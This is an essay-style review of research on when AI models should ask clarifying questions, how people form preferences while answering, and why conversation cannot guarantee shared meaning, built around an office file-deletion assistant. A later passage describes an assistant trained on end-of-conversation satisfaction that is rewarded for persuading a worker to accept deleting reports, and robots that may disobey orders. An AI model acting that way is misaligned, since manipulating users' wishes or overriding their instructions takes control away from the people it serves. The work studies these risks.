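The assistant should ask whenever 50p − 40 is less than 9, that is, when p is below 0.98. (Below 0.02, it can act on reading B instead, for the same reason.) When p is 0.9, which most people would call fairly sure, acting is worth only 5.

The threshold falls if mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose the worker can restore the files from a recycle bin and have the assistant try again, which reduces the value of the outcome by 3 in total. Acting is then worth 10 − 3(1 − p), and the assistant should ask only if p is below two thirds. Asking is also worth less when the answer is unreliable. If the answer is right with probability r, and the assistant acts on whatever it hears, asking in the original folder is worth 50r − 41. An assistant that is already 90 percent sure gains from asking only if r is above 0.92. If the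 worker sincerely says yes to "superseded drafts" but means something else by it, r is lower and neither side notices.

Decision theorists have called this kind of quantity the value of information since the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for a question q as

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

where b is the model's current belief about what the person wants, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action given that belief. For each possible answer y, b_y is the belief the model would have after hearing it. The model should ask if VoI(q) is greater than the cost of the question. In the folder with p = 0.9, V(b) is 5 and either answer leads to a belief worth 10, so the question is worth 5 before its cost and 4 after.

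A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. Under the formula, the assistant should therefore not ask the worker to choose between readings A and B when they happen to pick out the same files. That is sensible for today's task, but the assistant doesn't learn which reading to use for the next folder. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts authorisation among the things an answer can change, so asking for permission may be worthwhile even when the assistant knows which files the worker means.

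People make a rough version of this trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues gave 125 people scenes such as one in which a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. When the list was long, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if a cocktail and a soft drink seemed equally likely. When the list was short, the same uncertainty made them more likely to read out the whole list. In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to act or ask after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher out of 100 when the instruction left two options open instead of one, but a third option added nothing. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. Under the formula, the third option and the higher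 stakes would both have had a larger effect.

### Estimating the value with a language model

A real assistant isn't given numbers like p, 10 and −40, so Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the probabilities. They ask it how likely each possible intention is, then ask again for each answer the user might give. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task. The method asked more questions when a right answer was worth ten times as much.

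It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was ahead at the three lowest of five penalty settings and behind at the two highest. At the highest, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. A correct calculation should not do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less accurate for diagnosing diseases.

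*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) combines this calculation with the assistance game in a method called REVOIR. For example, a user might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a 1947 film with several remakes. A language model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The method scales the scores to add up to one and uses them as the belief, though the true meaning may not be among the five. The model then drafts five possible questions. For each one, it simulates how a user who meant each hypothesis would reply, updates the belief, drafts the answer it would then give, and grades that answer against the hypotheses.

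The value of asking a question is the average grade minus a penalty for any words beyond the user's budget for reading and writing. REVOIR compares this with the value of answering immediately. If asking the best question has the higher value, the model asks it and repeats the process with the user's reply. The method looks only one question ahead, but it also accounts for the possibility that the model answers and the user corrects it, which earlier methods mostly ignored. As in the recycle bin case, acting can be an easy way to find out what someone meant.

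The first test used a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions. A second language model played the user and knew the intended meaning, and a third graded the final answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when its first answer ended the conversation:

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 |
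| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Ordinary prompting to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Rephrase the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's best score is about halfway between answering immediately and having the reference answer. Its gain over ordinary prompting is small, and a method that sampled twenty responses and chose among them did slightly better, at 0.564, but had to process more than three times as much text. REVOIR had a clearer advantage with the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, where it beat every version of ordinary prompting on correctness. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that tried only to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Under ordinary prompting, giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not consistently help, and it asked very few questions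 above the low reasoning setting.

REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, relying on their corrections instead. With one of its larger word budgets, the small model asked 2.4 questions per conversation instead of 5.2 and received 1.2 corrections, and correctness rose from 0.550 to 0.569. A variant that valued any reduction in uncertainty, whether or not it improved the answer, still asked 7.8 questions, down from 8.2, and received 1.5 corrections.

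With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered immediately and outscored all the methods that asked questions. It covered several meanings in one long answer, listing the actors from four versions of the film. The grading didn't penalise length, which favoured this approach, but it is much like the bartender reading out a short list. An assistant can't do the same with a deletion, since deleting the files that fit either reading would destroy the archive.

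The second test is closer to the folder. An agent plans meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The best version of REVOIR satisfied 59 percent of these preferences for types of user it had seen in examples and 56 percent for new ones. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it roughly matched that agent with one eleventh of the questions.

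All the tests used simulated users, which favours the view under test. A simulated user has an exactly defined goal, so the missing information is always available. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulated user from the first test against eight sets of human judgments. People agreed with it on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But they rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it rejected, so real users might correct an assistant less often than the simulated user did. REVOIR still performed fairly well when the simulated user sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess."

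### GATE and its study of 388 people

For evidence from real people, the main source is the 2023 study by Li and colleagues. Their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), lets a language model interview someone about what they want. Written out with weights, the sum of effort and specification error that it is meant to minimise is

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

averaged over users and the specifications s they produce. C is the effort, A is the error, and α and β set how much each matters. Li and colleagues did not have the model calculate this sum. They simply gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to write the most informative next question. They tried three kinds:

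- Invented cases, where the model makes up an example for the person to judge, such as an email address with a plus sign in the name.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread to feed a starving child.
- Open questions, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why.

People could add as much explanation as they liked to any answer. Combining well-chosen questions with open-ended answers was new. Someone who writes a prompt can say anything but isn't asked any questions. When a program selects examples for a person to label, the questions are well chosen, but the person can only reply with a label.

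Li and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their planned analysis in advance. Its 388 participants each worked with one method on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters look like valid email addresses. About 240 answered GATE's questions for five minutes. Another 86 had up to five minutes to describe their preferences in writing, and 61 labelled existing news articles. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used their earlier responses to predict their answers. The score measured how much those responses raised the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answers. A second, time-weighted score tracked that improvement minute by minute, so methods that improved the predictions sooner scored higher.

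In all three domains, GATE's predictions were better than those made with no information about the person, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with the invented cases. GATE beat people's own written prompts in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-weighted score. The yes-or-no questions did best in this comparison, beating written prompts in every domain. For recommending articles, GATE also did significantly better than labelling, especially with open questions. In moral reasoning, it had no significant advantage over written prompts, but each group had only about 20 to 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less.

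Written prompts did worst on email addresses, where they made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information at all. This may be due to chance, but some participants did not follow the rules they had written. One wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in .edu. A model that followed the written rule would have got that case wrong. Asking the participant about an invented .edu address would have exposed the problem. People also overestimated how much their prompts covered. On a seven-point scale, those describing their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

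*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares a model that relies on people's written prompts with one that relies on data about their choices, and finds that the prompts, which averaged 239 characters, contain too little information. When the researchers substituted AI-written prompts averaging 1,546 characters, the gap between the two models essentially closed. People's choices evidently revealed preferences that they had left out of their prompts.

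Other recent work extends the interviews. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), a language model interviewed people about their taste in images, and a second system used the interviews to predict their ratings. Across 30 participants, the system lost its advantage over a standard image-based predictor when the researchers left the interviews out. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model to ask better questions by penalising ineffective ones, and reports better results than earlier methods, but on conversations that GPT-4 generated. Such conversations may not reflect how people would respond. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the results gave a good idea of which methods would work best for articles and email addresses, but not for moral reasoning.

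Some of GATE's results fit poorly with the idea that the person already holds the answer. Participants said the questions raised issues they had not considered, more so for stolen bread and email addresses than for articles. Someone who has never thought about whether an email address can end in .edu has no existing judgment for the model to retrieve. To check whether the interviews had changed people's preferences, Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a prompt, and found that similar proportions answered yes. That rules out a large shift in one direction, but people could still have changed their minds in opposite directions, and writing a prompt may itself lead people to work out what they think.

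## The view that people work out what they mean while talking

When an interview raises an issue someone has never considered, their answer may not report a view they already held. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised this doubt in the title of a 1991 paper on asking people what they value: "Is there anything in there?" Someone can have general values and firm opinions about familiar cases, yet form a preference about an unfamiliar case, known as a constructed preference, only when somebody asks. The office worker, for instance, may decide what should happen to a ten-year-old annual report only while reading the assistant's question.

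*The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review article by Slovic, opens with a story about three baseball umpires that illustrates this idea and two rivals. The first umpire calls pitches as they look. He represents the view that people report their values with some error, as they would a body temperature. The second calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values directly, like the multiplication table. The third, who represents the idea in this section, says pitches are nothing until someone calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence favours this third view. The assistance game assumes the second, since the human in it knows θ and the robot has to learn it.

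### Preferences that depend on the question

Much of that evidence comes from gambling. Slovic and another psychologist, Sarah Lichtenstein, ran one experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, wins 12 chips | 1/12, loses 24 chips | +9 chips |
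| Long shot | 2/12, wins 79 chips | 10/12, loses 5 chips | +9 chips |

Players first chose one of the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two about equally often, but 88 percent of the time they put the higher price on the long shot. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent priced the long shot higher. An observer would conclude from these players' choices that they preferred the safer bet, and from their prices that they preferred the long shot.

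According to Slovic, the form of the question directs attention. A price is an amount of money, so when asked for one, people start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work, designed an experiment to discredit it, and found the same reversals.

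*The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006), a book with the same title as the article, applies the idea to law, marketing and environmental policy. Its preface gives everyday examples. Patients are far more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90 percent of people are alive five years later than if they hear that 10 percent are dead. Shoppers who would choose a small television over a medium one may switch to the medium one when the shop adds a large one.

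This complicates the measure of specification error. If a person's answer depends on the form of the question, q, their judgment is f_q(x) rather than f(x). A model could match someone's choices perfectly and still mispredict the prices they would name, and the formula doesn't specify which set of answers it should have learned.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond casinos. The two bets above have the same average result, so players had little reason to prefer either, and nobody would expect a student's wish to keep the only copy of a thesis to reverse with the wording of a question. Slovic also reports that reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people can evidently settle on a preference with enough practice. But an assistant that chooses its questions well will ask mostly about close and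 unfamiliar cases, where preferences are least settled. CoAlign, the tool for teaching a concept to a classifier, led all four of its users to sentences they could no longer label.

### Building a definition of "respectful"

If people form preferences while answering, a system could help them do it carefully. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system built for this, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA). In the paper's main example, a blue agent moves around a grid divided into four orchards. It owns one orchard, and three grey agents own the others. The blue agent earns a reward for picking apples but nothing for picking up garbage. The user tells the system that the blue agent should behave respectfully, and the system tries to find out what this user means by "respectfully".

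The method first groups more than a thousand recorded runs by similarity and takes the most typical run from each group, so that the examples are varied. The user watches these runs one at a time and writes a few sentences about whether the agent was respectful and why.

A language model then reads the explanations and guesses which features the user is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests features the user has not mentioned, such as whether the agent takes other agents' apples or helps with the garbage. The user says whether the guess is right and whether the suggestions matter. A user whose view has changed can go back and explain the first examples again. In principle, this "preference construction loop" continues until the user's idea of respect stops changing.

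Only after that does the system ask about the cases it finds hard. It gives a language model the whole conversation and a further run, τ (tau), and reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful", p₁ and p₀. The uncertainty is

U(τ) = 1 − |p₁(τ) − p₀(τ)|

U is 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.90 when they are 0.55 and 0.45. The system asks the user to explain the run with the highest U, adds the explanation to the conversation, and repeats this until no run's U exceeds a set threshold. The language model then uses the conversation to judge new runs, and its verdicts can serve as the reward for training an agent.

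CoAlign also showed users cases chosen for their difficulty, but it never showed them a theory of what they meant. IRDA shows users its theory in words, so they can easily correct it but can also easily adopt it.

### What the two studies found

Blair and colleagues tested the system on 21 people who defined respectful behaviour in the orchards, and on nine who decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. To save time, they let each user go through each loop only once. After the dialogue, everyone labelled the same 50 cases. The researchers used 20 to test the models and the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* is the 2025 version of this work.

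| | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between participants (kappa) | 0.336 | 0.460 |
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The percentages for respectful behaviour are balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on respectful runs and its accuracy on disrespectful runs, so guessing scores 50%. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree completely.

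Participants had quite different ideas of respect. Blair and colleagues found twelve features in the participants' explanations. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Some thought it acceptable to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done it first. Only two participants used the same set of features. A network trained on all 630 labels therefore did no better than guessing, while IRDA reached 68 percent with four examples per person.

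For the driving dilemmas, labels worked better than dialogue. Eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise deaths, eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying the law, and people agreed more about the verdicts than they did for respectful behaviour. A network that received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers learned these rules well from labels alone and was 14 points more accurate than the dialogue. The dialogue also took more than eighteen minutes, whereas 30 labels would take about seven, judging by the time people took to label all 50 dilemmas. They labelled after the dialogue, so they had already had some practice. For respectful behaviour, the dialogue also took about twice as long as labelling, but it was 9 points more accurate.

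The driving study had only nine participants, and the gain from reflection could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. All the participants came from one university. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* says the system used GPT-3.5, while the earlier version says GPT-4 Turbo made the guesses about features. Both are far behind current models, so the accuracies probably understate what such a dialogue could achieve now. The two versions also differ on what information the model without reflection received. According to the 2024 version, it saw only what people wrote before the reflection began. If so, it also lacked their explanations of the uncertain cases, and part of the improvement may come from the extra examples.

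Even taken at face value, the improvement doesn't show that people were constructing preferences. Only 7 of the 21 people in the first study went back to revise their explanations. In the second study only one of nine did, yet the gain was no smaller. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* concludes that reflection helps people communicate their preferences whether or not those preferences change. That is a good reason to have the dialogue, but it fits equally well with the view that people already know their preferences and need help expressing them.

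### Asking people why they skipped the gym

Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) try the same idea at greater length in health software. Their paper, *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, concerns agents that help people exercise or eat better. Such an agent keeps a record of what the user wants and why, and the record goes out of date. In an alignment dialogue, the agent and the user look for places where the record no longer matches the user and correct them. In one example, a user, John, complains about his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation, and John replies that he only wants more variety and would like to add swimming.

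John's wishes have changed since he set up the schedule, so questioning him more at the start would not have helped. In another scenario, the agent urges him to cycle to work for his health, but he cycles for the sake of the environment. The agent's advice happens to be right even though its record of his reasons is wrong.

The researchers showed six such scenarios to 13 people in two online focus groups and asked them to imagine being John. Most found it annoying or beside the point when the agent kept probing for deeper reasons, even when they understood the purpose. They thought the agent sounded sarcastic or passive-aggressive when it acknowledged John's values, and they found it weird when it asked whether a lapse was a one-off to decide whether to update its record. They were happier when it suggested an alternative. The participants read scripts rather than talking to an agent, but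 their reaction is a problem for any method that depends on asking people to reflect.

Chen (2026), in *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, followed this up with 234 people who talked to a scripted chatbot. Each person named a health goal and three situations in which they might not keep to it, and the chatbot discussed one of those situations with them. One group answered open questions, such as why a factor mattered to them and how it made them feel. A second group answered focused questions about the people they were with, their circumstances and their values. The third group answered the focused questions by choosing from lists.

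| | Open "why" questions | Focused questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of the dialogue (out of 7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Completeness of the reasons recorded (out of 5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Pride in their own efforts (out of 5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |

Multiple-choice questions were easy to answer but left people feeling that the chatbot had missed some of their reasons. People had a worse experience with the open questions and felt less proud of their efforts, possibly because "why?" sounded like a demand for justification. Shame and guilt depended on how prone a person was to feel shame, and the style of questioning made no clear difference. Overall, the differences between the question styles were small, and focused questions did fairly well.

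People rarely named a value, even when the chatbot asked for one. About 15 percent of answers to the focused question about personal values did so, since 51 percent contained anything new and 30 percent of those mentioned a value. The rate for the open question "Why is it important to you?" was almost the same, at about 14 percent. People may have had no ready-made value to report, or they may not describe a missed workout in those terms. Chen favours treating alignment as an understanding that the user and the system build together and keep revising. But the participants rated a summary of their own reasons, and no one tested whether the chatbot's later advice would have suited them better.

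### Is the model learning from the person or changing them?

A system that helps people form their views can also put views into their heads. In interviews after the orchard study, many participants told Blair and colleagues they had begun with a simple idea of respect, often about boundaries, and had refined it along the way, which some credited to the examples. At least five said the system's guesses and suggestions had led them to reconsider. The suggestions helped some participants narrow down what mattered and introduced others to aspects they had never thought about. One participant considered the suggestions but kept the original definition.

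The accuracy figures can't show whether the 9-point gain came from the system learning more about people or from moving them towards its own guess. People labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the study measured how well the model matched judgments that the dialogue may have changed. For example, someone with no opinion about garbage might agree when the system suggested that a respectful agent would pick it up, and then label the cases accordingly. The model would score well on those cases even if its suggestion had been arbitrary, while the version without reflection would miss the change and score worse.

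Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *What Do You Mean?*, tested whether what people mean can change during a conversation. A scripted agent asked 20 people to plan a good activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco and proposed that "good" meant thrilling. Fifteen agreed. The agent then told them that the friend's social media showed a passion for baking, and offered a sourdough class, which it said was not thrilling. Twelve of the fifteen switched to the class.

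That may overstate the agent's influence, because the agent had also supplied a relevant fact. Someone who had meant "good for my friend" all along would switch after hearing about the baking without changing their concept. The earlier agreement is more worrying, since the script steered people towards "thrilling" before asking for their own definition, and nobody knows what they would have said unprompted. But when the same agent proposed that a memorable party was a crowded one, all 20 disagreed, so people evidently don't accept everything a chatbot suggests, at least on subjects they know as well as parties.

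In a second study, 16 people discussed the same topics with a language model that could respond freely. One said it brought up ideas they could not have thought of. Others described it as "forcing" or "assertive" when it kept offering its own versions of what they meant. Four of the 11 who completed the final survey felt its suggestions had not followed their definitions.

A better experiment would randomly give half of the orchard participants the suggestion about garbage and the other half the one about other agents' apples, then have everyone label the same runs. If the groups' labels differed, the suggestions would have had an effect, but not necessarily a bad one, since a good question also makes people think of things. The researchers would then give each group the other's suggestion and have everyone label the runs again. If the two groups now agreed on average, the order of the suggestions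 would not have mattered, and it would be reasonable to say that the dialogue had helped people clarify what they meant. If the first suggestion still predicted their labels, the system would have supplied part of the concept itself. The casino players failed the same kind of test, which used choices and prices instead of suggestions. Having people label the runs again a week later, without the system, would show whether they stood by their labels.

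Neither Blair and colleagues nor Habibi and colleagues ran such a comparison. Li and colleagues came closest with their check on GATE's interviews, but it could rule out only a large shift in one direction.

Even if researchers could measure the influence exactly, developers would still have to decide which judgments a system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem. It replaces the single reward function of an ordinary decision-making model with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ represents what the person wants and can change in response to what the AI does. The same event can then have two scores, depending on whether it is judged by what the person wanted before the change or after it.

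Suppose the office worker mildly wants to keep the old annual reports, so deleting them is worth −4 and keeping them is worth 0. After a persuasive chat about clutter, the worker is pleased to see them go, and deleting them is worth +4. An assistant trained to maximise the worker's satisfaction at the end of the conversation will score 4 by persuading the worker and deleting the reports, and 0 by keeping them. Its training therefore rewards persuasion even if the worker was right the first time.

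Scoring the deletion by the worker's original wishes would remove that reason. But it would also penalise an assistant that truthfully told the worker that the archive already holds copies of every report, leading the worker to sensibly change their mind. Requiring the deletion to fit both the worker's original and later wishes would rule it out in either case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural definitions of alignment for such settings and finds a similar problem, since each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. It also argues that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence when people's preferences can change.

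The wider field increasingly treats alignment as something that continues while people use a system. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 172 papers to define alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. It also lists damage to human values among the risks that motivate the research, because an agent that acts on people's values may also shape them.

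For a file-deleting assistant, it might be enough to keep the worker's first answers, point out which ones have changed, and ask whether the worker stands by the new ones. An exercise coach is a harder case, because people who sign up for one have asked it to change what they do. John wants to stay at home on a wet evening, but he also wants to be fit in the long run. Chen and colleagues call the choice between those two wishes a moral challenge and don't resolve it.

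## The view that conversation cannot guarantee shared meaning

Suppose the office worker had a completely settled idea of "old", and the assistant asked about it for an hour without influencing the answers. The two could still mean different things by the word. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A conversation gives the assistant a finite number of answers.
2. Any finite set of answers fits more than one concept.
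3. Some of those concepts disagree about cases that nobody has discussed.
4. Asking for a definition doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant also has to interpret the words of the definition.

If all four steps are right, talking cannot guarantee that the assistant will treat the next file as the worker would. We can check the second step by counting. If a worker has judged 20 of the 100 files in a folder, each of the other 80 could still be "delete" or "keep". That leaves 2^80 ways of sorting the folder, about a million billion billion, that fit everything the worker has said. For any file the worker hasn't judged, exactly half of them put it under "delete". Nearly all of these ways of sorting follow no rule a person would think of, and much of the debate is about how much that helps.

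### Quine's rabbit and Kripke's sum

The best-known example comes from Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses it means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. The speaker says yes to a second rabbit and no to an owl. But those answers fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one.

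Asking a speaker what a word means may not settle the matter, because each clarification uses words that could themselves need clarifying. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's argument for this, in which a linguist tries to work out whether "gavagai" means a whole rabbit or only part of one. The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to show that the word means the whole animal. But the linguist first has to translate "is the same as", and the speaker's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

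Quine concluded, more radically, that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about what those theories describe. Other critics point out that if Quine were right, people would not even know what they themselves mean.

Quine's example is fairly harmless for an assistant. An assistant that took "rabbit" to mean "undetached rabbit part" would still fetch the right animal, because the two translations fit the same situations. The third step needs concepts that eventually give different answers. Saul Kripke gave a famous pair in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He considers someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and defines an operation called "quus",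 which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has done fits both "plus" and "quus". Asked for 68 + 57, they will say 125, but a sceptic can say that the answer consistent with their past use of "plus" is 5.

The person might reply that they were following a rule, such as combining two heaps of marbles and counting the total. The sceptic can reinterpret "counting" too, as something that matches ordinary counting only for small heaps. Wittgenstein's own example is a pupil who learns to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, sincerely believing that they are going on in the same way.

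On Kripke's reading, nothing in a person's mind or past behaviour makes it true that they meant "plus". Other people count someone as meaning "plus" because the person's answers generally agree with theirs, and they correct the answers that don't. Many philosophers reject both this conclusion and Quine's. The practical argument requires only that the assistant can't be sure from the answers what the worker means by "old", even if the worker means something definite.

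### When the right reading is not on the list

An office assistant is more likely to consider two sensible readings of "old" and miss the one the worker means than to adopt a reading as strange as "quus". Suppose the worker means reports on projects that have closed. The assistant asks whether "old" means drafts that a later version has replaced or everything from before a certain date. Most of the closed projects ended years ago, so the worker picks the date. The assistant then deletes the early reports of a project that is still running after ten years.

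The value-of-information rule can't prevent this, because it uses the assistant's own list of readings. With the same values as before (10 for deleting the right files, −40 for the wrong ones and −1 for a question), an assistant that gives all its probability to A and B expects the answer to settle the matter:

expected value of asking = 10 − 1 = 9

Now suppose that the worker means C in 20 percent of cases and picks the nearer of the two options. Then:

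true value of asking = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 − 1 = −1

The worker would have been better off if the assistant had left the folder alone, an outcome worth 0. More questions about A and B would not reveal the problem. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each reading by how likely the answer would be under that reading, so a reading that starts at zero stays at zero. Once the worker has picked the date, the assistant is certain of B, and no further question seems worth asking.

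It helps a great deal if the assistant also offers "neither" as an answer. If every worker who means C chooses it and the assistant then leaves the files alone, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Asking is worthwhile as long as more than one in eight of these workers choose "neither". To choose it, they would still have to notice that the date is not quite what they mean.

### Assistance games with a wrong model of the person

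Researchers who work on assistance games have studied this problem for years, mostly with robots and simulated people. The standard game makes the problem hard to see because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explains, researchers normally assume that both players know how likely the robot thought each goal was at the start. The human can then work out what the robot believes after every move. A worker who knew that C was missing from the assistant's list would presumably mention it, but a real worker cannot see the list.

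According to Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, even robots that keep track of their uncertainty consider only which of their hypotheses is right, and never whether any of them is. In one example, a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's list of possible goals says nothing about height above the table. The researchers' solution uses a number called β (beta), which measures how closely the robot expects people's actions to follow their goals:

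P(action | goal, β) ∝ e^(−β × cost of the action under that goal)

The robot treats the person's actions as random when β is 0 and as perfect when β is very large. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the goal. If no goal on the list explains the pushes well, the estimate of β falls, and the robot can detect that it doesn't understand the person.

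This has a limit, which the researchers acknowledge. A robot may explain a push fairly well with a wrong goal and dismiss whatever doesn't fit as a slip of the hand. A longer list of goals makes this more likely, and only a lot of varied input will eventually rule out every wrong goal. The assistant's two-option question is an extreme case because A or B perfectly explains whichever answer the worker picks, so nothing suggests that a reading is missing. An open question at least gives the worker a chance to say something that fits neither.

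The assistant may also be wrong about which answers the worker thought they could give. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will misjudge their taste, as the standard observer did with Alice and the bakery. Similarly, an assistant may assume that the worker considered "neither" and rejected it, when the worker never realized it was an acceptable answer.

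In the worst cases, the robot comes to believe the opposite of what it should. But in randomised simulations of five kinds of mistake, the median loss was zero for each kind, because the robot's mistaken beliefs usually didn't change what it did. Freedman and colleagues add that the mistake is easy to detect when a person does something the robot had thought impossible, and say the robot should then fall back on a safe behaviour.

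One natural precaution is to start with a longer list of features the person might care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a person who gives a robot orders, some of them bad. The robot works out what the person wants and may disobey. It did better than a robot that always obeyed when its list of features was accurate, and also when the list included irrelevant ones. When the list was missing features, the robot could do worse than one that always obeyed.

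Milli and colleagues also found that a robot with only one order to go on should nearly always agree with it, because it can usually find some set of preferences that makes the order a good one. If it often can't, its list of features is probably too short. A robot that obeyed its first ten orders while running this check, and kept obeying if it failed the check, did better when features were missing and no worse when they weren't.

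Language models make long lists easier to produce. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' REVOIR method, the model can replace its guesses after each message, so a reply that mentions closed projects could lead the model to add C to the list, but a worker who only picks the date gives it no such clue.

It is unclear how much a small error in a robot's model of a person matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error can lead to a large error in the goals the robot infers. But under some further assumptions, the error in the goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, and in the paper's experiments, better models of people consistently led to better inferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning what they like. A robot that treated them as learners generally did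 better than one that assumed they already knew, even if it was wrong about how they learned. In almost every case, a robot that ignored their learning was worse than no help.

### How much people's concepts differ

Some of these differences exist between people too, even for ordinary words. The first experiment in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested 1,799 people in the United States, half on common animals and half on well-known politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and 36 pairs of other animals or politicians. For each pair, they said which one was more similar to the target (is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?) and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. Every pair appeared twice.

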